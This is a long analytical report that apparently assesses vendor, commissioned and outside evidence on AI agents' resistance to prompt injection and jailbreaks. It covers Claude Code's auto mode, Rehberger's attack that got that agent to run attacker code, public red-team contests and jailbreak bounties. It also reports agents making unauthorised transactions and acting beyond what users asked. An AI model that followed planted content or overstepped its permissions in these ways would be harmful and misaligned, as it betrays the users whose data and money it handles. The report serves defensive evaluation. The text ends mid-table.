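At least one vendor has become more cautious in its general statements about safety. Anthropic wrote on the *Claude Opus 4.8* product page that extensive testing "ensures" that the model meets the company's standards. For Opus 5.5, it wrote that testing "is designed to help ensure" this. The newer wording describes an aim, which is easier to defend than a guarantee. Anthropic sets the standards itself, so under either wording a buyer would need to know what they require.

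### The same model through an API

Many businesses use a vendor's model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send the model text and receive its replies. VentureBeat reports that the 0.5% success rate for browser attacks on Opus 4.8 applies to Anthropic's own products, Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork, and that the API supplies the model without those products' safeguards. If a company built its own browser agent on the API and added no protection, attacks like those in the test would succeed at a rate closer to 31.5%.

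The company's risk could be lower or higher than that. Its agent might visit only a few trusted websites, or be unable to send messages or spend money, but it might also have access to more private data than the agent in the vendor's test. The company also decides whether to use extended reasoning, which nearly doubled the unprotected browser rate for Opus 4.8. Vendors cannot test every combination of tools, permissions and instructions that customers might choose.

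Instructions alone can greatly reduce how often a model acts without permission. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions, and recorded how often they did something the user had not authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests. When OpenAI added a policy telling the model when to stop and ask for approval, the rate fell to 7.4%. OpenAI's own agent includes this policy by default, but developers who build other agents without one could see rates closer to 38.0%. The tests did not involve attackers, but an attacker who wants an agent to make a payment also benefits if it doesn't ask first.

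Even customers of the finished product may not get the advertised rate. The browser results for Opus 5 cover the model without safeguards and the model with auto mode on. Anthropic says that Claude Cowork always runs probes on incoming content, even when auto mode is off. A customer who leaves auto mode off therefore has a level of protection that the browser results don't cover. The attack success rate for that customer is probably between zero and 3.7%, but the published figures don't show where.

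When Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, Anthropic sends a reply from Opus 4.8 instead, and for blocked biology requests it uses Opus 5. A robustness figure for Fable alone would not cover those replies.

VentureBeat advises buyers to ask the vendor, in writing, which published figure applies to their installation. It also suggests treating any use the vendor has no figure for as untested, and running a separate injection test before deploying an agent. Buyers who ask may find that an impressive figure applies only to a product they don't plan to use.

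### Unfavourable results

Vendors publish some results that make their products look bad, which suggests that their reports are more than advertising. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 was less robust than Opus 4.7 in coding and computer use. It also reported that Opus 4.8 refused 81.7% of malicious computer tasks, compared with 89.3% for Opus 4.7, apparently because the newer model was more willing to start work without considering what the task was for. Two months later, the company reported that Sonnet 5 resisted browser and coding attacks better than Opus 5 when neither had safeguards.

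Some explanations for poor results are harder to check. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.8 struck a better balance than Opus 4.7 between resisting attacks and avoiding false alarms on honest content. That could justify a somewhat higher attack success rate, but Anthropic did not publish false-alarm rates alongside the attack results, so readers have to take its word that the trade-off was worthwhile.

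OpenAI did not draw attention to the fall in its connectors score, but it did publish it. It also keeps a dated list of changes to the Astra card, including a correction to health results made after the company found a mistake in the test's configuration. Such a list lets readers see when and why a figure changed, so anyone comparing old and new copies of a card is less likely to mistake a correction for a change in the product.

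Publishing more can put a vendor at a disadvantage. Anthropic published the highest injection rates of the four vendors in the spring of 2026. VentureBeat argued that one of them, the 31.5% for Opus 4.8, looked like a liability but was the most solid evidence in the comparison. Google published no rate for Gemini 3, so rivals had no bad number to quote. Buyers who choose the vendor with the lowest published figure without asking which tests are missing give every vendor a reason to run easier tests or publish fewer results.

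## A test paid for by the vendor: Claude Code's auto mode

When people doubt a vendor's own figures, the vendor can pay an outside organization to run a test. Anthropic did this in the summer of 2026 for auto mode, a setting in its coding agent, Claude Code. Before auto mode, Claude Code normally asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions.

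Anthropic introduced the setting in *Auto mode for Claude Code* as a research preview for customers on its Team plan. In August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic also claimed in the August announcement that no attack in "an independent evaluation" had succeeded against any of its models with auto mode on.

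### What auto mode checks

Anthropic argued that permission requests no longer protected people very well. Users approved 97% of the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off.

In an earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes two layers of protection. A probe scans what Claude reads, such as files and web pages, and adds a warning if something looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. Before Claude acts, a classifier checks whether the action is dangerous and whether the user has authorised it. The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed commands, but not Claude's explanations or anything Claude has read. This keeps text on a hostile web page from reaching the classifier directly, and keeps a hijacked Claude from arguing for an action. The drawback is that the classifier cannot always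 determine where a detail in a command came from.

Claude Code lets the agent read files, and edit files inside the project folder, without checking with the classifier. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns the decisions to the user.

The engineering post also gives error rates for an early version. On 10,000 ordinary actions from sessions run by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went further than its user wanted. On its own, a quick filter that errs towards blocking would have missed 6.6% of those 52, but it would also have stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions. Anthropic therefore added a slower check that can overrule the filter, which interrupts users less often but misses more. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was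 "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes systems.

### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to run the evaluation described in its announcement. Trajectory Labs ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and Anthropic had not seen the scenarios. An attack succeeded if, outside the test, it would have caused an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

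Trajectory Labs tested three Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex has a setting similar to auto mode, called Auto-review. Trajectory Labs also ran both products with permission checks off. Anthropic published the rates in the table, and the counts are those rates multiplied by 720 runs per model.

| Product and setting | Successful attacks | Rate |
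|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | 0 of 720 on each model | 0% |
| Claude Code, permission checks off | About 2 of 2,160 across the three models | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| Codex, permission checks off | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

The bound for tests with no successes allows a true success rate of up to 0.4% for each Claude model in auto mode if all 720 runs were independent, or up to 4.1% if the ten repeats of each scenario always gave the same result. Testing three models does not lower the second figure much, because all three faced the same scenarios and came from the same developer.

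The second row of the table is more of a problem for the claim about auto mode, because the attacks almost never worked on the unguarded models either. Anthropic wrote that it included those models "to illustrate the power" of several layers of defence, but auto mode had only about two successful attacks to prevent. If it had made no difference, and the two successes had fallen at random among the 4,320 runs, both would have landed in the runs without auto mode about a quarter of the time. The test is good evidence that these particular attacks rarely work on Anthropic's newer models, but it could hardly show what auto mode adds. It measured the effect of OpenAI's safeguard much more clearly, finding that it cut successful attacks by about 69%.

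Anthropic's in-house browser test of Opus 5 is better evidence that auto mode helps than Trajectory Labs' test. About 48 attacks (3.7% of attempts) succeeded in Anthropic's test without auto mode, and none succeeded with it. Trajectory Labs developed its attacks against the older Opus 4.7, and they could have succeeded against an unguarded Opus 5 in at most about 0.3% of runs. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because the tasks and tools differed. Still, buyers would have learned much more from an outside test with attacks as effective as Anthropic's.

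### Old attacks on new models

The attacks were originally aimed at Opus 4.7, which wasn't among the models in the results, so every product in the evaluation faced transfer attacks. Anthropic presents this as a strength because the attacks were new to every model, and it does prevent a vendor from training on the test. But nobody adjusted the attacks after seeing how Opus 5 or auto mode responded, and in the laboratory experiments such adjustments often broke a defence.

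Anthropic also had a strong reason to fix the weaknesses of Opus 4.7 before it released the later models. If it did, attacks that relied on those weaknesses would fail even if the later models had other weaknesses. The announcement doesn't give the success rate against Opus 4.7, which would have shown how strong the attacks were. The 19.03% success rate against Codex shows that some of them worked.

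The comparison with OpenAI is fairly reliable for these attacks. Anthropic did not publish the number of scenarios in which attacks succeeded against Codex in Auto-review mode, but with ten runs per scenario, 42 successes require at least five scenarios. If Codex and a Claude model were equally vulnerable, and attacks succeeded against only one of them in exactly five scenarios, the chance that it would be Codex all five times would be about 3%, the same as five coin tosses all landing heads. OpenAI's agent did worse in tasks that required it to use a browser through screenshots.

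Several details limit how far a buyer can generalize from the comparison. Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same browser tools, which it had built itself, and did not test the safeguards in either company's own browser extension. This made the comparison fairer but less like the products many customers use. Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at high effort. Anthropic says it wanted to test Sol at its best, although extended reasoning had made Opus 4.8 easier to attack in the browser. A footnote to the announcement says OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, which could change the results.

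### Commissioned and independent

In its announcement, Anthropic calls the evaluation "independent" and also says "we commissioned" it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) describes it as "an independent evaluation by Trajectory Labs".

The two words don't necessarily contradict each other, because a paid evaluator can still meet Adan and colleagues' definition of independence. Anthropic's lack of access to the scenarios suggests that Trajectory Labs had some freedom over the method. The test also covered the latest public versions of the products, which many outside tests cannot do. But the announcement does not say who defined success, who decided to use attacks developed against Opus 4.7, or whether Anthropic could have blocked publication of bad results.

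Trajectory Labs could answer these questions by publishing a report, but it does not appear to have done so as of mid-November 2026, so the public has only the client's summary. Outsiders cannot repeat the test without the scenarios, and they cannot work out where between 0.4% and 4.1% the bound should lie without results for each scenario. "Commissioned, with unseen scenarios" would describe the evaluation more accurately than "independent", even if advertising law may allow the latter.

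The day after the announcement, Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. He accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve one action after another. An outside study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), had already tested an earlier version on 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. Ji, Li and colleagues call it the first independent evaluation of auto mode, but it involved no attackers, so it can't confirm the result on prompt injection.

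### Apollo's attacks and the 1,053 testers

Anthropic's announcement also reports a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, and this exercise is more informative for buyers about the classifier. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones the classifier had missed. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had never shared with Anthropic.

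On these held-out attacks, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over all the attacks, shared and held-out, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic doesn't give the final rate for the held-out attacks alone. If they also started at 12%, it would be

$$0.12\times 0.5+0.88\times 0.02\approx 7.8\%,$$

so the improvement was probably not limited to attacks that Anthropic had studied. That makes this a better-designed check than a retest on known attacks, though here too the results come from Anthropic's own account.

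The 7% is consistent with the zero from Trajectory Labs. Apollo's exercise measured how often the classifier missed an attack already present in a session, whereas Trajectory Labs' attacks first had to hijack Claude, and almost none did. Multiplying the two rates to show that successful attacks are extremely rare works only if attacks that hijack Claude are no more likely than others to get past the classifier. An adaptive attacker would look for one that does both. Anthropic warns that the 7% applies to deliberately hostile attacks and is not the miss rate in ordinary use.

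The most widely quoted figures in the announcement compare auto mode with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed six that the testers had refused, and both allowed 110.

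Testers also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This supports Anthropic's argument that constant requests wear people down.

However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose own files were at risk. Knowing they were in a study could have made them more careful, but they did not know it was about dangerous commands. Anthropic reports no comparison with people who had been told to look for danger, and it concedes in its engineering post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for a user who checks every action carefully.

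More importantly for a claim of robustness, nobody had designed the commands to deceive the classifier. An 89% success rate at spotting obvious dangers doesn't show how often auto mode would catch disguised ones. It still let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, a miss rate that Willison also pointed out.

Anthropic's last comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Another AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The rates could also differ just because the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in one group than in the other.

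### Rehberger's challenge

Some Anthropic staff made stronger claims than the announcement did. Willison quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying, before the announcement was published, that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Boris Cherny, also of Anthropic, posted that layered defences could reduce indirect prompt injection to approximately zero on unseen attacks, according to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026).

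Security researcher Johann Rehberger, who publishes as wunderwuzzi, tested whether the zero would hold against an attack aimed at the product. In three small trials of five runs each, he got Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode to run an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of runs.

Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports the attack succeeding in three of five, three of five and four of five runs. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is 15% to 95% for three successes in five, and 28% to more than 99% for four in five. Pooling the trials gives ten successes in fifteen and an interval of 38% to 88%, but even that is rough because the trials used different variants of the attack. Rehberger himself called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". The rates also exclude any earlier drafts of the attack that failed.

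Even the lowest of these limits is far above the bounds from the commissioned test, so bad luck in a few runs cannot explain the difference. Crosley points out that Rehberger's attack was not in Trajectory Labs' set, so both results can be true. If 2% of comparable scenarios had such a weakness, a random set of 72 would contain none of them 23% of the time. Attackers also don't choose scenarios at random. Rehberger needed only one that worked, and he could build it for the specific product he was attacking.

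His result shows that auto mode doesn't stop every attack. It doesn't refute Anthropic's statement about the 720 runs, and fifteen runs of one attack can't establish how often customers will be successfully attacked. But a successful attack could do serious harm, because an attacker who can run code on a developer's computer may be able to access whatever the developer can. According to Willison (2026), Claude detected the intrusion in a few runs and issued a command to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked it.

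### Whether it was prompt injection

Rehberger described his attack as an indirect prompt injection. A commenter on the discussion site Lobste.rs disagreed, because Claude had never followed malicious instructions from the website. Willison accepted the correction and suggested calling it a "confused environment attack", in which the agent's environment leads it to do harm.

If indirect prompt injection means planted instructions that the system obeys, the commenter has the better argument. Anthropic could then say that its result for prompt injection still stands, and that Rehberger had found a different problem. But the name makes no difference to the user, whose agent read something from a stranger and ended up running the stranger's code. Wu's broader remark covered "every attack", so renaming this one does not make the remark correct. A buyer who had relied on the zero would have needed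 to know in advance that the test excluded such attacks.

### Anthropic's reply

Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which closed the report as "Informative", according to Crosley. The company told him the product was working as designed. It also said, in his paraphrase, that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, "not a security guarantee". The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* adds that Anthropic did not respond to The Register's request for comment and had made no public statement about the finding by the start of September.

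If the paraphrase is accurate, the reply is consistent with the caveats in the August announcement, which says that auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves. But a customer who read only the headline result, or remarks by Anthropic's staff, would have expected more than a convenience feature. Anthropic had also made the setting the default, so many people would use it without reading about its limits.

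Rehberger and Willison both recommend running coding agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access and no access to passwords or private files. A sandbox limits the damage from an attack whether or not the classifier recognises it. Anthropic agrees in its engineering post that sandboxing is safe but says it takes work to maintain, since each new capability needs its own configuration.

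On October 22, Anthropic updated the announcement to say that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic wrote that the findings had helped it strengthen auto mode across its products, but that the published data is only for Claude Code. The update doesn't mention Rehberger's attack, and neither Anthropic nor Trajectory Labs appears to have published a retest by mid-November.

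Such a retest would need more runs than the original trials. If someone repeated Rehberger's attack fifteen times on a current version and it never worked, the true rate could still be as high as 18%. The retest would also have to use the current software. Trajectory Labs tested version 2.1.205 of Claude Code, and by November 12 the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* was describing version 2.1.322, so neither the zero nor the 60% to 80% measures the product Anthropic's customers now have.

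## Public competitions, bounties and leaderboards

Rehberger broke auto mode on his own, with an attack that Anthropic's commissioned testers had not tried. An open contest offers hundreds of people money to find such attacks, and records how often they fail and succeed.

### Two contests run by Gray Swan

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan held what was then the largest public contest of this kind. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to manipulate agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios. Participants could talk to the agent directly or plant instructions in something it would read. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded and that every model failed in every scenario. UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors, and prizes totaled $171,800. An AI judge scored the attacks, and government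 experts decided appeals.

Gray Swan (2025) published success rates per attempt, which ranged from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The best attackers had little trouble breaking even the most robust models. The top five contestants each finished with 924 different breaks, so the organisers ranked them by speed. There were only 968 combinations of model and scenario, and some models were added late, so the five had probably run out of combinations to break.

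Gray Swan withheld the names of seven of the 22 models, whose rates ranged from 2.99% to 4.64%. It did so at the laboratories' request, perhaps because some models in the contest had not yet been released. Buyers cannot tell whether a product they now use is one of the seven.

Dziemian and colleagues describe a later Gray Swan contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which had 464 participants and tested 13 models. It ran for three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Attacks succeeded least often against Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

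One contestant in the Arena also came up with an attack template that a vendor's own team might never have thought of. It worked, with small changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and the same contestant wrote all 63 versions that the organisers identified.

The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled the aliases for each contestant so nobody could favour a particular model. They also asked vendors to switch off any filters in front of the models, and turned off extended reasoning in most models. Contestants could read the whole conversation before they attacked, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The rates therefore apply to bare models facing a well-informed attacker, and a finished product might do better.

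Dziemian (2026) writes in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that more effort always produced more breaks, with no sign of a plateau. Contestants kept succeeding at a steady rate, but some successes reused a strategy that had already worked. Opus 4.5 resisted attack in most scenarios, so the steady rate doesn't mean that every scenario can eventually be broken.

Anthropic proposed the Arena and commented on its design, and an Anthropic model came first. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also co-wrote the paper. Hiding the models' names guards against bias among contestants but not in the choice of scenarios. Staff from UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also gave feedback on the scenarios, which makes a biased choice less likely.

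### Counting the attempts

Published accounts of the Arena differ on the number of attempts. The paper's introduction gives "240K+", CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives more than 250,000, and Dziemian gives "272,000+". The exact count, after the organisers removed duplicates, was 271,588, which rounds to the 272,000 in the paper's abstract. The two lower figures are correct but imprecise. The plus sign in Dziemian's figure is a small error, unless he included duplicates.

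What counts as an attempt makes a much bigger difference to the success rate. Contestants submitted only 67,634 of their attacks for judging, and 8,648 passed, which is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

A similar difference may explain a discrepancy in the 2025 contest's figures. The paper gives an average success rate of 12.7%, which The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* repeats, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only 3.4%. If the 12.7% counts only submissions, the two contests had almost the same overall results. Either way, the paper's breakdown shows that planted instructions succeeded far more often (27.1%) than direct chat (5.7%).

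### How winning attacks become a benchmark

Contests take months to organise, so Gray Swan keeps the best attacks and runs them against other models. After the 2025 contest, it used a stricter AI judge to filter the successes and then took up to five for each combination of model and scenario. The resulting Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark has 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840, so nearly every model must have failed at least five times in nearly every scenario.

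Gray Swan ran these attacks against 19 models, including two that were not in the contest. One attack per scenario broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten per scenario broke almost all of them on most models.

The choice of attacks can favour some models over others. The Arena's benchmark of 2,679 attacks took up to nine successful attacks from each combination of model and scenario, but only 44 came from Opus 4.5, because few attacks had succeeded against it. Those attacks worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Most of the benchmark comes from weaker models, so its average makes a strong model look safer than attacks developed against strong models would.

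### How a benchmark ages

A benchmark becomes less informative once developers train on its attacks. Suppose that after such training the success rate on the old set falls from 10% to 1%, but equally strong new attacks still succeed 8% of the time. Most of the apparent improvement then comes from training on those specific attacks, and a buyer who sees only the old set's results cannot detect this.

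Gray Swan planned to keep ART private to prevent companies from training on it. But the laboratories that sponsored the 2025 contest received all of its attacks, including those Gray Swan selected for ART. Sponsors' later models may therefore score better on ART partly because the sponsors had already seen the attacks, which would put companies without the data at a disadvantage. Gray Swan said the data would help sponsors test their next models, and there is no evidence that any sponsor trained on it.

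After the Arena, Gray Swan shared attacks less widely. Each participating laboratory receives the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only UK AISI and CAISI receive all the attacks. Competitors therefore do not see the attacks that beat a company's closed models, and Gray Swan can still use those attacks as a test. Developers whose models did worst receive the most training material, since contestants found roughly 1,700 working attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 60 on Opus 4.5.

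The other remedy is to add new attacks. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Gray Swan's Andy Zou criticised existing benchmarks because their harmful behaviours are fixed in advance and their attacks do not adapt. Gray Swan plans quarterly contests with new scenarios and the latest models, but the benchmark remains a fixed list until each new round.

### The MLCommons Resilience Gap

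MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, does not publish its attacks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) argue that developers can inflate their scores by training against public prompts or tuning their models to satisfy public judges. Their benchmark, released in October, applies known jailbreak techniques to every system, with one message per conversation, and doesn't involve a contest.

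The testers first send 264 harmful requests without any disguise, 24 in each of eleven categories such as violent crime and privacy. They then send jailbreak versions of the same requests. The Resilience Gap (RG) is the fall in the non-violating response rate (NVR), which is the share of replies that comply with a safety standard:

$$\text{RG}=\text{NVR}_{\text{baseline}}-\text{NVR}_{\text{attack}}.$$

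Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems. On average, the share of safe replies fell by 7.57 percentage points, from 88.92% to 81.35%. In three smaller systems, it fell by an average of about 21 points. If all eight systems count equally, the share rose slightly on average in the other five, so the three smaller systems account for the entire overall drop.

Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe replies when under attack than when not. Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations besides genuine robustness. The systems may not have understood the disguised requests, or the AI judges may have made mistakes. A system may also refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests, which would improve its score but make it less useful.

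A small gap between a system's rates of unsafe replies with and without an attack doesn't necessarily mean the system is safe. If one system's rate rises from 1% to 5% under attack and another's rises from 20% to 22%, the second has the smaller gap, but most buyers would be better off with the first.

Outsiders cannot repeat the test without the attacks. MLCommons keeps the records for authorised auditors and researchers, and a member organisation has already reviewed the attack software. MLCommons also publishes its judges' error rates. It has withheld each system's results for individual categories because those rates are still too high, which is more caution than most vendors show with their own figures. The first results include no closed commercial models, so they can't help a buyer choose between products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

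### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, compares closed models with open-weight models on 17 benchmarks for different risks, including prompt injection. iAfrica and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report the following success rates for injection attacks. iAfrica specifies that its figures are for up to 15 attacks.

| Model | Developer | Attack success rate |
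|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% |

Anthropic's models came close behind Google's. The difference between the two Gemini models is too small to matter to a buyer, but Google's and Nvidia's results differ by far more than noise could explain. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, said companies that host an open-weight model themselves need to know how it behaves by default.

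In July, the best rate for a model not made by Anthropic on a Gray Swan benchmark was 16.5% within fifteen attempts. Google's models may have improved greatly since then, or the tracker may use weaker attacks or different safeguards.

Some of the companies that Gray Swan ranks have also given it money. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped sponsor the 2025 contest, and Gray Swan describes itself as a partner to laboratories in securing their models. It also sells automated attack tools and monitoring for AI agents, so it benefits commercially when buyers worry about prompt injection. Nvidia worked with Gray Swan on 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks.

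Gray Swan says that it funds its public evaluations independently and controls its findings. If so, no laboratory pays for its place in the ranking or can block a bad result. Gray Swan would still have an incentive to please any company that pays it for other work, but the published results show no obvious favouritism. Nvidia, for example, helped with the benchmarks, yet its model came last on prompt injection. An outsider would need the attacks, the model settings and the scoring rules to check the ranking properly.

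### Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks

A vendor can also offer a bounty for breaking its own product. Anthropic offered one for universal jailbreaks that got past its Constitutional Classifiers on the subject of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These classifiers screen what users type and what the model writes. A model generates their training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

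Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that more than 3,000 hours of attacks had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning that nobody found a method that got the protected model to answer most of the test questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would. The 3,000-hour figure is conservative, since Anthropic estimated 4,720 hours from usage logs, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

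Anthropic ran the bounty through HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. It invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and about 183 of those invited took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, and each participant had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted towards payment if an AI grader judged it at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's answer.

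Participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six at half detail, but none answered more than five at full detail. Whether any report counts as "universal" therefore depends on the definition. Sharma and colleagues require success on the "vast majority" of questions. A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), gives that definition as only "a majority". Nine reports would meet this looser standard if half detail were enough.

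One participant appeared to have a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a software error that let the model write up to 128 more tokens (pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged the reply. This result would refute a claim about the whole product, though not one about the classifiers alone.

The system in the bounty also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. Anthropic then built a more practical version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test, it blocked about 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. But the bounty hunters never attacked this version, so a buyer can learn little about it from their 3,000 hours of testing.

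### Later jailbreaks and the 2026 version

Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, describe further bounties in which attackers had eight target questions. The first system in the table uses separate classifiers for the user's message and the model's reply. The second uses an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the message. The third screens everything with a classifier that uses little compute, then checks whatever it flags with one that uses more. The final system adds probes that read the model's internal activity. The third column counts attacks that got answers to at least six questions at half detail.

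| System | Effort | Serious attacks found | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 queries | 13 | Four at half detail, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 queries | 2 | One at half detail, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 queries | 5 | None at full detail in the bounty, but outside experts found some |
| Final system | More than 1,700 hours | Lowest rate of the four | None at full detail |

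The original result guaranteed little. Attackers found four universal jailbreaks of the first system, which Anthropic had set to refuse far fewer ordinary requests than the system in the 2025 bounty. However, two attacks of this general kind lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, so an attacker may get past the classifier and still receive wrong answers.

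The evidence that exchange classifiers are more robust is weaker than it appears from the rates. If the first two systems were equally vulnerable per query, the second would still do at least this much better by chance about a quarter of the time. The final system is more practical than its predecessors, since it flagged only 0.05% of real traffic in a trial.

Anthropic's main claim for the final system is that no attack got it to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. For the first two systems, a jailbreak counted as universal with only half that detail. The claim alone therefore does not rule out a universal jailbreak of the final system by that lower standard.

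### What an unclaimed prize can prove

An unclaimed prize is evidence that a successful attack is hard to find, at least for the people who looked. If attackers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of $\lambda$ per hour of work, the chance that they find none in $T$ hours is

$$e^{-\lambda T}.$$

Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of about $3/T$, as in the calculation for failed attempts. For 1,700 hours, the bound is one universal jailbreak per 570 hours, or about fourteen weeks of full-time work for one person. That much work would deter a casual attacker, but a small team could do it in a month.

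The calculation assumes that future attackers are like the participants. Anthropic selected participants in the 2025 bounty partly for their ethical judgement, which is sensible but excludes the people Anthropic most needs to stop. The choice of attackers can change the result. Participants in the bounty for the two-stage system failed to find a full universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

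The size of the reward affects who takes part and how hard they try. Anthropic paid $95,000 in the 2025 bounty, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. Experts who could earn much more elsewhere may not have taken part. Sharma and colleagues also note that participants were paid once they reached half detail, so they had little reason to develop a stronger attack.

Anthropic also chose the questions, set the pass mark and published the results. HackerOne or the participants might be able to confirm parts of the account, but other outsiders would need the reports and the grading records to check it.

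A failed search for jailbreaks is stronger evidence of a model's resistance when the same method succeeds against other models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes such a comparison, which the nonprofit FAR.AI ran in July 2026. FAR.AI combined publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, and tried them on each of four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost for those models above $14,200.

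That figure is a lower bound for this search, and someone with an unpublished technique might spend less. But the successes against Grok and Gemini show that the attacks could defeat safeguards on major commercial models. When a competition covers only one product and nobody claims the prize, readers have no similar evidence of the attackers' ability.

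## Tests and flaw reports by outsiders

Anyone who can buy access to a product can attack it and publish the results, without a contract or an invitation. These outsiders choose their own attacks and don't need the vendor's approval to publish unfavorable results. But they usually see less of the product than the vendor does, and many of them have something to sell.

### Cisco's study of fifteen models

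In May 2026 the networking company Cisco published a test of 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang, of Cisco's AI security research team, analysed each model's replies to 2,006 single prompts meant to make it break its rules. They also analysed a total of 1,456 longer conversations with the models, in which the attacker could react to a refusal and try again. Depending on the model, attacks succeeded 2.19% to 64.91% of the time with single prompts and 7.89% to 88.30% of the time in conversations. The table shows results for seven of the 15 models.

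| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
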